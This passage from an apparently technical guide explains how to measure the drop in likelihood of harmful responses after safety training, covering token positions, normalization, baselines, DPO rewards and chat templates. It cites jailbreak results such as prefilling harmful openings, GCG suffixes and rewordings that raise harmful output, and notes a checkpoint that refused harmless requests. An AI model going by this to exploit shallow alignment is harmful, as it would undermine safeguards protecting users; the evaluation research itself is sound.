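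Sun and colleagues present the sustained divergence as evidence of deep alignment. It shows that the model's output changed at every depth. But their first training stage teaches a fixed pattern of assessing, identifying, justifying, refusing and redirecting, and a model that has learned that pattern will differ from its base at most positions, even where a harmful continuation was never likely. Scoring harmful texts token by token would test for deep alignment more directly.

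Bach and colleagues attribute the early peak to token-by-token training itself, which they argue sends weaker gradients to later positions. Sun and colleagues' result counts against this explanation, because they also trained token by token and got no such decay. Qi and colleagues attribute the peak to the data instead. People don't normally write examples of an assistant starting a harmful answer and then refusing, and a model that always opens with a refusal never reaches the later harmful positions during reinforcement learning, so it gets no penalty there. When Qi and colleagues added examples that switch from a harmful start to a refusal, the divergence on harmful text extended deeper. The data explanation fits both results better.

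So it is reasonable to expect the change to peak early in the response for a chat model trained on ordinary refusals. If a model deliberates first, the change appears wherever the model was trained to decide whether to refuse, and whoever is measuring it has to look for that point.

### What an early change does to each score

The drop on a text splits exactly at any position k:

$$\Delta(y\mid x)=\Delta(y_{\le k}\mid x)+\Delta(y_{>k}\mid x,\,y_{\le k})$$

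The first part is the drop in the likelihood of the opening, and the second is the drop in the likelihood of the rest of the response once the model has written that opening.

If nearly all the change is in the opening, the length-normalized drop depends mostly on how long the chosen texts are. A 10-nat drop in the opening averages 0.1 nats per token over 100 tokens and 0.01 over 1,000. Two groups testing the same models on the same prompts could therefore report averages that differ by a factor of ten if one cut answers off at 100 tokens and the other at 1,000, even though their sums would be nearly the same.

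Scoring only the first k tokens avoids this dilution and excludes later stylistic drift. But it only covers the openings in the dataset, and a model can begin a harmful answer in many other ways. The score also depends on k. In response 1, k = 2 captures only 4 of the 10 nats if they are spread evenly over the five tokens. With a model like Ma and colleagues', the first five tokens are part of the assessment, which comes before any decision. Harmful answers from an outside dataset contain no assessment, so their opening scores would largely measure how unlikely the model is to skip its usual format.

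Some measurers put a compliant opening into the context and score only what follows. For response 1 this gives a drop of zero, even though safety training made the full text 22,000 times less likely. The zero measures only how much less likely the harmful remainder is once the model has started to comply. That matters wherever an attacker can write the beginning of the response. Qi and colleagues found that as they prefilled more tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%, as one would expect if the score drops little after the opening. Reporting the drops for the opening and the remainder separately covers both ordinary use and prefilling with the same scoring pass.

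### Comparing texts of different lengths

Length normalization is easier to justify when the question is which of two different texts a single model favours, because every extra token lowers a sum. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, show how much depends on it. They computed ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. On the validation pairs of AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset, they got these results:

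| Model | Accuracy with averages | Accuracy with sums |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54% | 42% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 53% | 42% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54% | 40% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53% | 40% |

When token scores are summed, all four models score the rejected response higher in most pairs. When they are averaged, the chosen response scores higher in slightly more than half of pairs. Chen and colleagues note that chosen responses are usually longer, which lowers their summed scores.

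Normalizing by length also changes the standard against which Chen and colleagues judge the models. This standard is an idealized accuracy, which a model would reach if it optimized its training objective perfectly. They calculate it for a range of values of beta, and for Gemma-7B-IT the median is 73% with averages and 93% with sums. The model falls short by 19 percentage points with averages and 53 with sums. Chen and colleagues warn that the averaged version may not mean much in practice, because nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalized likelihood. The responses users receive are sampled according to their unnormalized probabilities.

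A log-likelihood drop compares one text under two models, so both scores are sums over the same number of tokens. Dividing by that number changes how texts of different lengths compare and how much each contributes to a mean, but it can't change the sign of a text's drop. The usual argument for normalization, that sums penalize long texts, is therefore weaker here.

Ranking accuracy is also a poor substitute for measuring the drop. Suppose the chosen response has 20 more tokens than the rejected one, and each extra token lowers its log-probability by one nat, so that it starts 20 nats lower. DPO could shift the difference by 15 nats in its favour, making the chosen response over a million times more probable relative to the rejected one, and the ranking would still be wrong. Chen and colleagues prove that with a beta of 0.1 the loss on this pair has to fall to about 0.13 before the ranking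 flips. When they trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had flipped by the point of lowest validation loss.

Averages work well when the texts are nearly the same length by design. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, tested how fine-tuning shifts a model's stance on animal welfare. They wrote 50 questions, each with two answers that share most of their vocabulary and differ in length by 1.26 tokens on average. At two nats per token, that difference would still bias a comparison of summed log-probabilities by about 2.5 nats. They subtracted one answer's average log-probability from the other's, and unmodified Llama-3.2-1B favoured the pro-welfare answer by 0.774 nats per token. Harmful answers and refusals are rarely this close in length, since a refusal may take one sentence and a harmful answer two pages.

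### The end-of-text token

A model ends its response by producing a special end-of-text token. If S includes that token, it is the log-probability that the model writes exactly this text and stops. Otherwise, it is the log-probability that the response begins with this text.

The end token can outweigh all the other tokens combined. Suppose the comparison model ends a harmful answer with probability 0.9, while the safety-trained model usually adds a warning and so stops at that point with probability only 0.01. The end token alone then adds 4.5 nats to the measured drop, even though the harmful content is as likely as before. The end token can also hide a real drop. If the comparison model is a pretrained base model that wasn't trained on the chat version's end marker, it might give that marker a probability of one in a million, compared with 0.9 after safety training. The end token then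 contributes −13.7 nats, which changes response 1's total from 10 nats to −3.7. A text that training strongly suppressed would appear to have become 40 times more likely.

The early peak is not unique to safety training, and changes near the end of a response are common in other kinds of training too. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) used a symmetric measure related to KL divergence to study two models trained by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The average divergence was highest near the beginning, declined through the middle and rose modestly towards the end, where the models had changed how they format answers and stop.

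The safest approach is to leave the end token out of the main score and report the drop in its likelihood separately. A text cut off at a maximum length has no real ending, so adding an end token would measure how likely the model is to stop mid-sentence.

### Different tokenizers

Safety training normally leaves a model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) unchanged, so a text has the same tokens before and after training. Comparing per-token averages across model families is harder because their tokenizers can differ. Suppose a harmful text of 1,000 bytes becomes 250 tokens in one family and 200 in another, and safety training lowers its log-probability by 20 nats in both. The average drop is 0.08 nats per token in the first family and 0.10 in the second, a 25% difference due entirely to the tokenizers. Dividing by bytes instead gives 0.02 nats per byte for both.

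Per-byte scores are a fair common scale within one language but less reliable across languages, because the standard encoding uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and three for most Chinese characters. First-k scores may not be comparable across model families, since five tokens may cover four words in one family and three in another. Cutting the response at the same word for every model fixes this.

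Sums need no such conversion, since both sums are for the same string. Every model's sum is slightly too low, because most strings can be split into tokens in more than one way and scoring counts only the standard split.

### Averaging over texts or over tokens

A per-token score can be averaged across texts in two ways. The first is to average the score within each text and then take the mean of those averages, which for the two responses above is (0.2 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.125 nats per token. The second is to pool all the tokens, which gives 35 nats over 550 tokens, or 0.064 nats per token. The pooled figure is about half as large because response 2, which has the lower average, supplies 91% of the tokens.

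Averaging per text gives each response equal weight, which suits a claim about responses. Pooling all the tokens gives long responses more weight, and perplexity over a whole dataset is normally calculated this way. A mean of sums also gives long texts more weight if small changes accumulate along them. In this example the mean is 17.5 nats, and response 2 contributes five-sevenths of it. If a write-up gives only "the average drop" in nats per token, readers can't tell which calculation produced it.

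### What to report

The most useful figures to report are the summed drop, the length of each text in tokens and bytes, and the drop at each token position. Readers can calculate the average drop per token or per byte from the sum and the lengths, but they can't recover the sum from an average without the lengths.

A profile by position should report how many texts are behind each point. Sun and colleagues average at position k over the responses that have at least k tokens, which is sensible, but the set of texts then changes along the curve. With responses 1 and 2, the mean drop is 1.025 nats over the first five positions, 0.025 from position 6 to 50, and 0.05 from position 51 on. The curve doubles at position 51 only because response 1 has ended. *Sparse but Critical* instead plots against the fraction of the response completed, which includes every text at every point and lines up the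 endings. But this misaligns the openings, since five tokens are a tenth of response 1 and a hundredth of response 2, so counting from the start is better for finding a suppressed opening.

Averaging can also make the change look smoother than it is. *Sparse but Critical* found that individual responses from the reasoning models it examined had high divergence at scattered points throughout, which the average curve hid. Such spikes will show up if you plot a few individual curves beside the mean, or plot the median with percentile bands.

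For a short table, four figures per text are enough: the drop in log-probability over the first five tokens, over tokens 6 to 30, over the rest, and on the end token. Saving every token's log-probability under both models lets you change these ranges later without rescoring the texts.

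## Choosing the model to compare against

A log-likelihood drop is a difference between two models, so it depends on the comparison model as much as on the safety-trained one. Measurers have five main options:

| Comparison model | What the difference tells you | What else it mixes in |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base model | The effect of all training after pretraining | Learning to follow instructions and write like an assistant |
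| Instruction-tuned model before safety training | The effect of everything from the first safety stage onward | Ordinary training data in those stages |
| Checkpoint just before the stage under study | What this stage added to the earlier ones | Ordinary data in the stage; any earlier safety training is left out |
| Twin trained on the same data without the safety examples | The effect of the safety examples | Chance differences between runs, and the effect of whatever replaced the examples |
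| Unrelated model | Which of two models is less likely to respond harmfully | Pretraining data, size, tokenizer and every later stage |

Comparing against a twin, a model trained the same way but without the safety training, gives the closest measure of how much safety training lowers the likelihood of harmful responses, but someone has to train the twin. An instruction-tuned model without safety training may not exist either, because many developers mix refusals into the instruction data from the start.

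The base model is often the easiest to get, but it differs from the safety-trained model in many ways besides safety. When asked for a phishing email, it may continue the user's message or list similar requests instead of answering, and it usually hasn't been trained on the chat template. Instruction tuning can therefore make a harmful answer more likely before safety training makes it less likely. Suppose a harmful answer has a log-probability of −140 nats under the base model, −120 after instruction tuning and −135 after safety training. Safety training made the answer about 3.3 million times less likely, but it is still about 148 times more likely than under the base model.

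### Adding up the stages

Log-likelihood drops on the same text add up across training stages, because the intermediate models cancel:

$$\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi_3(y\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}+\log\frac{\pi_1(y\mid x)}{\pi_2(y\mid x)}+\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_3(y\mid x)}$$

Here π₀ is the base model and π₁ to π₃ are the models after each of three stages. For an invented harmful text, the numbers might be:

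| Model | Log-probability | Drop in this stage | The stage makes the text less likely by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −140.0 | | |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −152.0 | 12.0 | 160,000 |
| After DPO | −178.0 | 26.0 | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| After reinforcement learning | −180.3 | 2.3 | 10 |
| All three stages | | 40.3 | 3 × 10¹⁷ |

A paper could correctly report a tenfold reduction if it covered only the reinforcement learning stage, or a reduction of seventeen orders of magnitude if it covered the whole pipeline.

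The sum works only if every model scores the same text after the same prompt. Averages also add up over a fixed set of texts. Measuring each stage on harmful samples from its own comparison model changes the texts from stage to stage, so those averages generally don't add up. KL divergences don't either, for the same reason.

Percentage reductions from successive stages can't be added together either. If one stage cuts the harmful mass from 60% to 6% and the next cuts it to 3%, the reductions are 90% and 50%, and the total reduction is 95%.

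A stage's share of the total drop also depends on the order of training. Suppose either of two stages alone would cut the probability of a harmful response from 0.3 to 0.003, and running both does no better. Whichever stage comes second will appear to do nothing. The drop for a stage measures what it added to that pipeline, which may be far less than it would have done alone.

### Base models, and baselines that are already aligned

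Qi and colleagues compared base and aligned models from 2023 and 2024 on the 330 harmful instructions of HEx-PHI. A GPT-4 judge rated each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The base Llama-2-7B responded harmfully to 68.6% of the instructions and its aligned chat version to 0%. For Gemma-7B, the rates were 85.4% for the base model and 2.1% for the aligned version.

The gap is larger for Gemma in percentage points (83.3 against 68.6), but the ratio may well be larger for Llama. Gemma's rate fell by a factor of about 41. Llama's ratio isn't finite because the chat model gave no harmful responses, but zero in 330 independent tries would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.9%, which would make the reduction at least 75-fold. In several of the paper's other experiments, the same Llama chat model starts at 1.5%, which would make the reduction 46-fold.

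These gaps include the effect of all training after pretraining, and a very small change in behaviour can account for most of their size. When Qi and colleagues made the base models begin every response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmfulness rate fell to 2.1% for Llama and 1.0% for Gemma, without further training. The base models could already continue a refusal but seldom started one. This fits the finding that aligned and base models differ most at the first few tokens.

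Had the comparison models already been aligned, the same test would have shown almost no reduction. Further safety training could have lowered the rate by at most 2.1 percentage points for Gemma and by nothing measurable for Llama. Qi and colleagues faced this problem in their experiment with examples that switch from a harmful start to a refusal. Because Meta's alignment data were not public, they couldn't retrain Llama-2 from scratch, so they fine-tuned the finished chat model on 256 such examples. Plain harmful requests left little room for improvement, but attacks left plenty:

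| Attack on HEx-PHI instructions | Chat model | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Optimized suffix added to the request (GCG) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Worst response over many decoding settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

If the baseline model is already aligned, a small reduction in percentage points may only mean that the test was too easy. Log ratios don't have this problem, since a fall from 1.5% to 0.015% is 4.6 nats, the same as a fall from 60% to 0.6%.

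### Checkpoints from one pipeline

When developers release intermediate checkpoints, others can compare training stages directly. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, gives safety scores after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and for the final model. The rates below are for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, converted so that lower is better in every row.

| Test | Fine-tuned | After DPO | Final |
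|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: unsafe responses | 9.5% | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful requests in disguise: not refused | 16.5% | 48.5% | 39.5% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests of similar form: refused | 13.1% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

On HarmBench, the two later stages cut the rate of unsafe responses by factors of 1.56 and 1.53, or 2.4 combined. On disguised harmful requests, the final model complies 9 percentage points less often than the DPO checkpoint but 23 points more often than the fine-tuned one, so comparing only the last two checkpoints would show an improvement and miss the increase since fine-tuning.

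The results on harmless requests suggest an explanation. The fine-tuned model refused 13.1% of them, so part of its apparent safety came from refusing anything that looked like a jailbreak. DPO removed nearly all of these mistaken refusals, but it also removed many correct ones. Testing both checkpoints on harmless requests helps distinguish a change in safety from a change in how readily the model answers any request.

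### Twins from one checkpoint

The comparison model should start from the same checkpoint as the safety-trained model and use the same training data, order and settings, except that an equal number of ordinary examples replace the safety examples. Removing the safety examples without replacing them also shortens the training, which can change the result.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) shows how controlling for deletion can change the measured benefit. Its main experiment works in the opposite direction, removing training examples that weaken safety, and includes a control that removes random examples. For Qwen 3 1.7B, the GCG attack succeeded 47.7% of the time after training on all the data, 52.0% after random removal and 37.0% after targeted removal. Targeted removal therefore lowered the success rate by 10.7 points compared with the full dataset and by 15.0 points compared with random removal.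 For another attack, ActorBreaker, the reduction was 6.7 points compared with the full dataset but only 5.4 compared with random removal, though differences this small may be noise.

*Olmo 3* also describes a test close to a twin without safety examples, in which the developers repeated a development run of DPO without the safety prompts. They report the result only on nine general benchmarks. The average fell from 54.3 to 51.0, and more than half of that fall came from one coding benchmark, which dropped from 68.5 to 51.0. A single pair of runs can easily mislead. The coding benchmark fell almost as far when the developers added more coding prompts, so its drop is probably weak evidence about the effect of the safety data.

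Several recent studies compare matched pairs of models that both received safety training. These comparisons show which method works better, or whether a model's history matters, but not how much safety training achieves overall. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), two training methods that used the same prompts produced average harm rates of 4.5% and 11.5%.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested a new kind of safety training that penalizes unsafe content in the answer instead of teaching the model when to refuse. They trained two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in the safety method. They also compared two released models, o3 (old method) and GPT-5 Thinking (new method), which differ in many other ways. In the matched pair, human reviewers rated 13% of responses unsafe with the old method and 10% with the new one. For the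 released models, they rated 15% and 10% unsafe.

The difference was larger when a model graded responses to openly malicious prompts. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 10 percentage points, while the matched models were about equally safe. GPT-5's other improvements may have produced most of the gain. Yuan and colleagues suggest instead that the method works especially well on stronger models. Testing which explanation is right would require an otherwise identical GPT-5 with the old safety training.

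Comparing with the checkpoint just before safety training can also make a method look better because its starting point was worse. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained pairs of Qwen1.5 models from the same raw model. One model went straight to safety training, and the other first trained on 1,000 harmful answers. After identical safety training, HarmBench attacks succeeded at similar, near-zero rates on both. The reduction from the checkpoint just before safety training would very likely be larger for the model exposed to harmful answers, even though both ended up at the same level. However, when both were later fine-tuned on harmful answers, the previously exposed model's safety broke down faster at first.

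### How much unrelated models differ

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much models differ when their safety training is the same. They took one-billion-parameter base models from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset, and gave each base model the same safety training in two separate runs, changing only the order of the examples. They then sampled 20 responses from each of the 150 resulting models to each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts.

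All 150 models had the same safety training, but they failed to refuse at different rates. The pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variance, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety-training examples for 19%. These estimates are uncertain (the first could be anywhere from 12% to 70%), but an unrelated comparison model adds all three sources of variation to the result. Even a twin from the same pretraining run adds variation from the order of the examples, so it's worth training several copies of each twin and checking that the gap between the groups is larger than the spread within them.

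The models also differed in which prompts they failed on. After correction for sampling noise, per-prompt failure rates correlated at 0.984 between two copies of one base model, 0.811 between models pretrained separately on the same data, and 0.779 between models pretrained on different data.

Comparing against a model pretrained on different data can create a false reduction in harmful responses if evaluators choose prompts because that model complies with them. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts on which one model failed most often, using separate samples to choose the prompts and to score the model. Models pretrained on different data failed on those prompts about 8% less often, even though they had the same safety training. For copies of the same base model, the difference was only 0.6%.

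### Reading the reward in a DPO log

Anyone who trains with DPO gets a log-likelihood drop without extra work. In the standard code that Lambert reproduces, the reward of the rejected response is beta times its log-ratio to the reference model:

$$\text{rejected reward}=\beta\big(\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)\big)=-\beta\,\Delta(r\mid x)$$

The drop in log-likelihood is the logged reward divided by beta, with the sign changed. With beta at 0.1, a logged reward of −2.6 means that the response lost 26 nats and became about 200 billion times less likely. In theory the reward has another term that depends only on the prompt. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that this term cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. The code leaves it out, so the conversion is exact.

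The same logged reward of −2.6 means very different things at different values of beta:

| Beta | Drop in nats | The probability falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 260 | 10¹¹³ |
| 0.05 | 52 | 4 × 10²² |
| 0.1 | 26 | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 180 |

A plot of rewards therefore can't show how far the probability fell unless the value of beta is given. Beta also affects training, so a run with a different beta would produce a different model as well as a different reward scale.

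The reward leaves out all earlier safety training because it starts at zero, when the trained model and the reference are identical. In the three-stage example, the DPO log would end at −2.6. Measured against the base model, the same weights would give −3.8, because the 12 nats from supervised fine-tuning would also count. If the developers had run DPO in two rounds and reset the reference halfway through the 26-nat drop, the second log would end at only −1.3. Twins that begin DPO from different checkpoints have the same problem, since each log measures change from its own starting point.

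Changing the baseline afterwards takes little compute. Lambert points out that developers can compute the reference model's log-probabilities once and store them, because they stay fixed during training. To compare against an earlier model instead, developers can score the same responses under that model and add the difference between its log-probabilities and the stored ones to the original result.

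Some rewards are calculated without an earlier model. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a convention of setting the reference probability to 1 when there is no reference model. In the example, this would make the reward after DPO −17.8. Dividing that by beta gives −178 nats, which is the text's log probability after DPO, not how much training changed it.

SimPO, a variant of DPO, drops the reference model by design. According to *ξ-DPO* (2026), SimPO's reward is beta times the average log-probability per token. If the example response has 100 tokens and beta is 2, the reward falls from −3.04 before training to −3.56 after it. Only the change, −0.52, measures the reduction. Multiplying it by 100 and dividing by 2 gives the same 26-nat reduction as before.

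Even a correctly converted reward is usually an average over a batch of training pairs, so it is still better to score held-out harmful responses for a reported result.

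## Choosing the prompt and the chat template

A response's log-probability depends on all the text before it, and the user's request may be only a small part of that text. A chat template adds turn markers, speaker labels, line breaks and often a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). Changing any of these can change the measured drop in likelihood, even if the models, the request and the harmful text stay the same.

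*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) shows the templates of three model families side by side. The Llama 3 template has a system turn, a user turn and a header that opens the assistant's turn. The Gemma 2 template has no system turn and labels the assistant "model". The Qwen2.5 template includes a short system prompt with the model's name and maker. Someone who types out this template by hand could easily leave that prompt out.

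### Where the response begins

Suppose a template ends the assistant's header with two line breaks, and we leave them out. The safety-trained model gives nearly all its probability to the missing line breaks, so the first word of the harmful answer might get a probability of one in a million instead of one in a hundred. That lowers its log-probability by 9.2 nats for a reason unrelated to harm. For a base model that has never seen the header, the log-probability may fall by much less, so subtracting one model's score from the other's may not cancel the error.

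A stray space at the end of the prompt can cause a similar error. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so "Sure" with and without a leading space are different tokens with different probabilities.

A simple test catches most of these mistakes. The safety-trained model answers a few prompts with greedy decoding through its normal chat interface, and the scoring code is then run on those answers. Each token should be the most probable one at its position, apart from near-ties. If the first few tokens aren't, the scoring code is probably formatting the prompt differently from the chat interface. The write-up should give the exact prompt string, including the system prompt and line breaks, and state where scoring starts.

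### Base models and unfamiliar templates

Pretrained base models usually have no training on the chat template. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) compared how often base and chat models refuse 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. With Gemma's official template, the base Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense, so they switched to a modified template that labelled the assistant "assistant" instead of "model" and put colons after the labels. The base Qwen 1.5 0.5B had no trouble with its chat template. A commenter on the post suspected that the model's pretraining data already contained instruction examples, as Qwen2's did.

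For a third family, they removed the chat model's system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, because it might have taught the base model how to behave. This was a reasonable worry. One commenter reported that the base model Pythia-12B refused 13% of harmful requests with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, and 100% with that two-sentence system prompt. Many of these refusals were what the post calls incompetent refusals, in which the model claims not to understand the request or to be unable to help. The 87-point increase is more than twice the average gap between base and chat models in the main experiment, which was 42 points (48% against 90%).

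If each model gets the format it handles best, with plain text for the base model and the chat template for the trained one, the measured difference combines the effect of the format with the effect of training.

### Scoring both models in both formats

The remedy is to score the same harmful text four times, under each model in each of two formats. One format is the safety-trained model's native chat template. The other is a shared plain format that both models can read, such as the request after "Question:" and the response after "Answer:". Here is an invented example, in nats:

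| | Native chat template | Shared plain format | Lost by using the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −135 | −120 | 15 |
| After training | −150 | −126 | 24 |
| Drop from training | 15 | 6 | |

With the format held fixed, training made the text about 3.3 million times less likely under the chat template and about 400 times less likely in the plain format. Scoring each model in its usual format would compare a log-likelihood of −120 for the untrained model in the plain format with −150 for the trained model under the chat template, a drop of 30 nats or a factor of about 10¹³. Half of that drop comes from the change of format, because the chat template lowers the text's log-likelihood under the untrained model by 15 nats.

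The interaction term is the difference between the two drops:

$$I=\Delta(y\mid x_{\text{chat}})-\Delta(y\mid x_{\text{plain}})=15-6=9\ \text{nats}$$

If the difference between the two drops is near zero, the effect of training doesn't depend on the format, and one number is enough. Here the text's log-probability drops by 15 nats with the template and 6 nats without it, so its probability falls by a factor 8,100 times larger with the template. The average, 10.5 nats, would describe neither situation. The 15-nat drop applies to users who reach the model through its normal interface, and the 6-nat drop applies to anyone who can download the weights and leave out the template.

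Even the 15-nat drop may understate the effect of training if the base model can't process the template properly. Its score of −135 may be low because it tends to produce more markup instead of any answer. Scoring harmless answers of similar length in the same four cells helps to check this. If their scores also fall by about 15 nats when the base model is given the template, the loss probably has little to do with harm. Using an instruction-tuned comparison model already trained on the template avoids most of this problem.

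Outside researchers often can't run the full design on closed models. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* explains that chat APIs apply a template behind the scenes and limit what developers can control.

### How much the template changes harmful-response rates

In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran an early and unusually complete test of template effects. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with each of five templates, and tested every model with all five. They were measuring how much safety ordinary fine-tuning destroys, but the same design works for safety training. The rates below are the shares of 400 direct harmful requests from the DirectHarm4 set whose responses got the worst score from a GPT-4 judge. The two test formats shown both use Llama's chat markers, and one adds Meta's recommended safety system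 prompt.

| Model | Tested without safety prompt | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 2.75% | 0.00% |
| Fine-tuned without safety prompt | 11.00% | 1.08% |
| Fine-tuned with safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.08% |

Fine-tuning with the safety prompt raised the harmful rate by 18 points when the test included the prompt and by 4 points when it didn't. Fine-tuning without the prompt raised the rate by 1 point when the test included the prompt and by 8 points when it didn't. In both cases, the rate rose more when the test format matched the training format. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one at deployment.

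Testing the two models in different formats could even have reversed the conclusion. The original model's harmful rate is 2.75% when tested without the safety prompt, and the model fine-tuned without the prompt has a rate of 1.08% when tested with it. Comparing these two rates would suggest that fine-tuning made the model safer, although the harmful rate rose in both columns.

The chat markers also affect the harmful rate. The original model's rate was 2.75% with the markers and no safety prompt, but 11.75% and 16.25% when Lyu and colleagues tested it with two templates that lacked the markers.

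They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same mathematics problems, using only chat formats. After fine-tuning without the safety prompt, the rate of harmful responses fell from 27.25% to 22.75% when the model was tested without the prompt, and rose from 0.75% to 4.50% when it was tested with the prompt. The fall could be noise, since it comes from one fine-tuning run and 400 requests. The rise, from 3 harmful responses to 18, is less likely to be noise.

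Budathoki and colleagues studied distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's token probabilities. Their students were safety-trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-3B. They distilled each student on harmless instructions, once with its chat template and once with a non-chat format that introduces the task in ordinary words. The main tests used the chat template on the AdvBench, JailbreakBench, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench benchmarks. They repeated the SORRY-Bench and HarmBench tests in the non-chat format. They also repeated the HarmBench tests with parts of the chat template removed. The table gives HarmBench harmful-response rates (in %) before and after distillation with the chat template.

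| Test format | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full chat template | 12.2 → 39.8 | 11.6 → 19.6 | 17.7 → 30.8 |
| No markers for the start of text or end of turn | 16.4 → 25.8 | 15.7 → 23.4 | 32.4 → 38.4 |
| No role markers | 22.3 → 24.8 | 17.8 → 26.0 | 48.8 → 45.8 |
| Non-chat format | 35.4 → 42.6 | 17.8 → 27.6 | 33.9 → 38.6 |
| Request alone | 35.7 → 39.8 | 14.5 → 17.0 | 32.1 → 32.8 |

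The size of the effect depends on the format. For Llama, the increase is 27.6 points with the full template but only 2.4 without role markers. Much of the difference comes from the starting models. Removing the role markers raised the original Qwen's rate by 31 points, more than any distillation run in the study added on HarmBench under the full template.

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that changing the format affects the size of the degradation but not its direction. That holds for the students in the table when comparing the full chat template with the non-chat format, and it also holds on SORRY-Bench. Qwen is an exception because its rate fell by 3 points without role markers, although a difference that small on 1,600 test prompts could be noise.

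The Llama student distilled in the non-chat format is a stronger exception. Compared with the original model, its HarmBench rate was 17.6 points higher under the chat template, 2.1 points lower in the non-chat format and 7.5 points lower with the request alone. The 17.6-point increase may be a fluke. When the researchers repeated this distillation with two other training objectives, the rates under the chat template were 12.6% and 12.5%, close to the original model's 12.2%. But the 7.5-point fall is too large to attribute to the sampling of test prompts, so a test with the request alone would have shown this student as safer than the original model.

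The format can also change which training method looks safer. Under the chat template, Gemma's chat-distilled student gave more harmful responses on HarmBench than its non-chat counterpart (19.6% against 14.3%). In the non-chat format, the chat-distilled student gave fewer (27.6% against 34.8%). This fits Lyu and colleagues' experiments, where fine-tuning reduced safety most when the model was tested in the format used for fine-tuning.

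Both studies counted harmful responses instead of scoring fixed texts, so they don't show how many nats a template changes a text's log-likelihood by. But they show that the interaction can be as large as the training effect.

### Rewording the request

The wording of the request can matter even more than the template. Angell and colleagues asked Grok-3 for 25 plain, non-jailbreak rewrites of each of 309 harmful queries from StrongREJECT. They estimated the harmful mass for each wording by importance sampling, which samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the tested model and reweights the results.

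For one query, Phi-4's estimated harmful mass was 5.0 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the most harmful rewrite. The wording alone changed the estimate by a factor of 300 million, or 19.5 nats. For the same query, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.4 × 10⁻³.

This rewrite had the largest effect of the 25, so it shows how far wording can move the result, and a typical rewrite will move it much less. Angell and colleagues didn't check values as small as 5.0 × 10⁻¹² by direct sampling. Finding a single harmful response at that rate would take around 200 billion samples, and their largest direct samples had 10,000 responses per query.

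They did check the upper end by drawing, for each of 100 queries, 100 fresh responses to the original wording and 100 to the rewrite with the highest estimate. The share of queries with at least one harmful response rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. So the worst rewrites are more likely to produce harmful responses, even if the exact ratio for any one query is uncertain. Some of the difference may come from changes in meaning, since at least one of the published rewrites leaves out the original's explicit mention of violence.

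Taking the largest of 25 produces a big number even when no style of rewriting is more dangerous on average. Suppose the log harmful mass is normally distributed across wordings with a standard deviation of 5 nats. The largest of 25 will then lie nearly 10 nats above the mean, a factor of about 19,000. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), however, compared a main wording of HarmBench requests with paraphrases on seven models in 60 languages. For six of the seven models, the paraphrases taken together had a lower attack success rate than the main wording.

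Measurements of the reduction should use the same set of wordings for both models. Picking, for each request, the wording most likely to draw a harmful response from the comparison model would favour the safety-trained model, through the same selection effect that Chang and colleagues found with jailbreak prompts.

Whether to use the median or the mean over wordings depends on what you want to measure. The median describes a typical wording, and the mean gives the rate of harmful responses if users choose among the wordings equally often. If 24 wordings have a harmful mass of 10⁻⁶ and one has 1.5 × 10⁻³, the median is 10⁻⁶ but the mean is 6.1 × 10⁻⁵, almost all of it from the one bad wording.

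### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a chain of reasoning before its answer, so scoring a harmful answer straight after the prompt puts it where the model would almost never write an answer. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) uses a format in which the prompt is followed by a marker that opens the reasoning. Scoring an answer directly after that marker would treat it as the start of the reasoning. Scoring it without the marker would largely measure how unlikely the model is to skip its reasoning.

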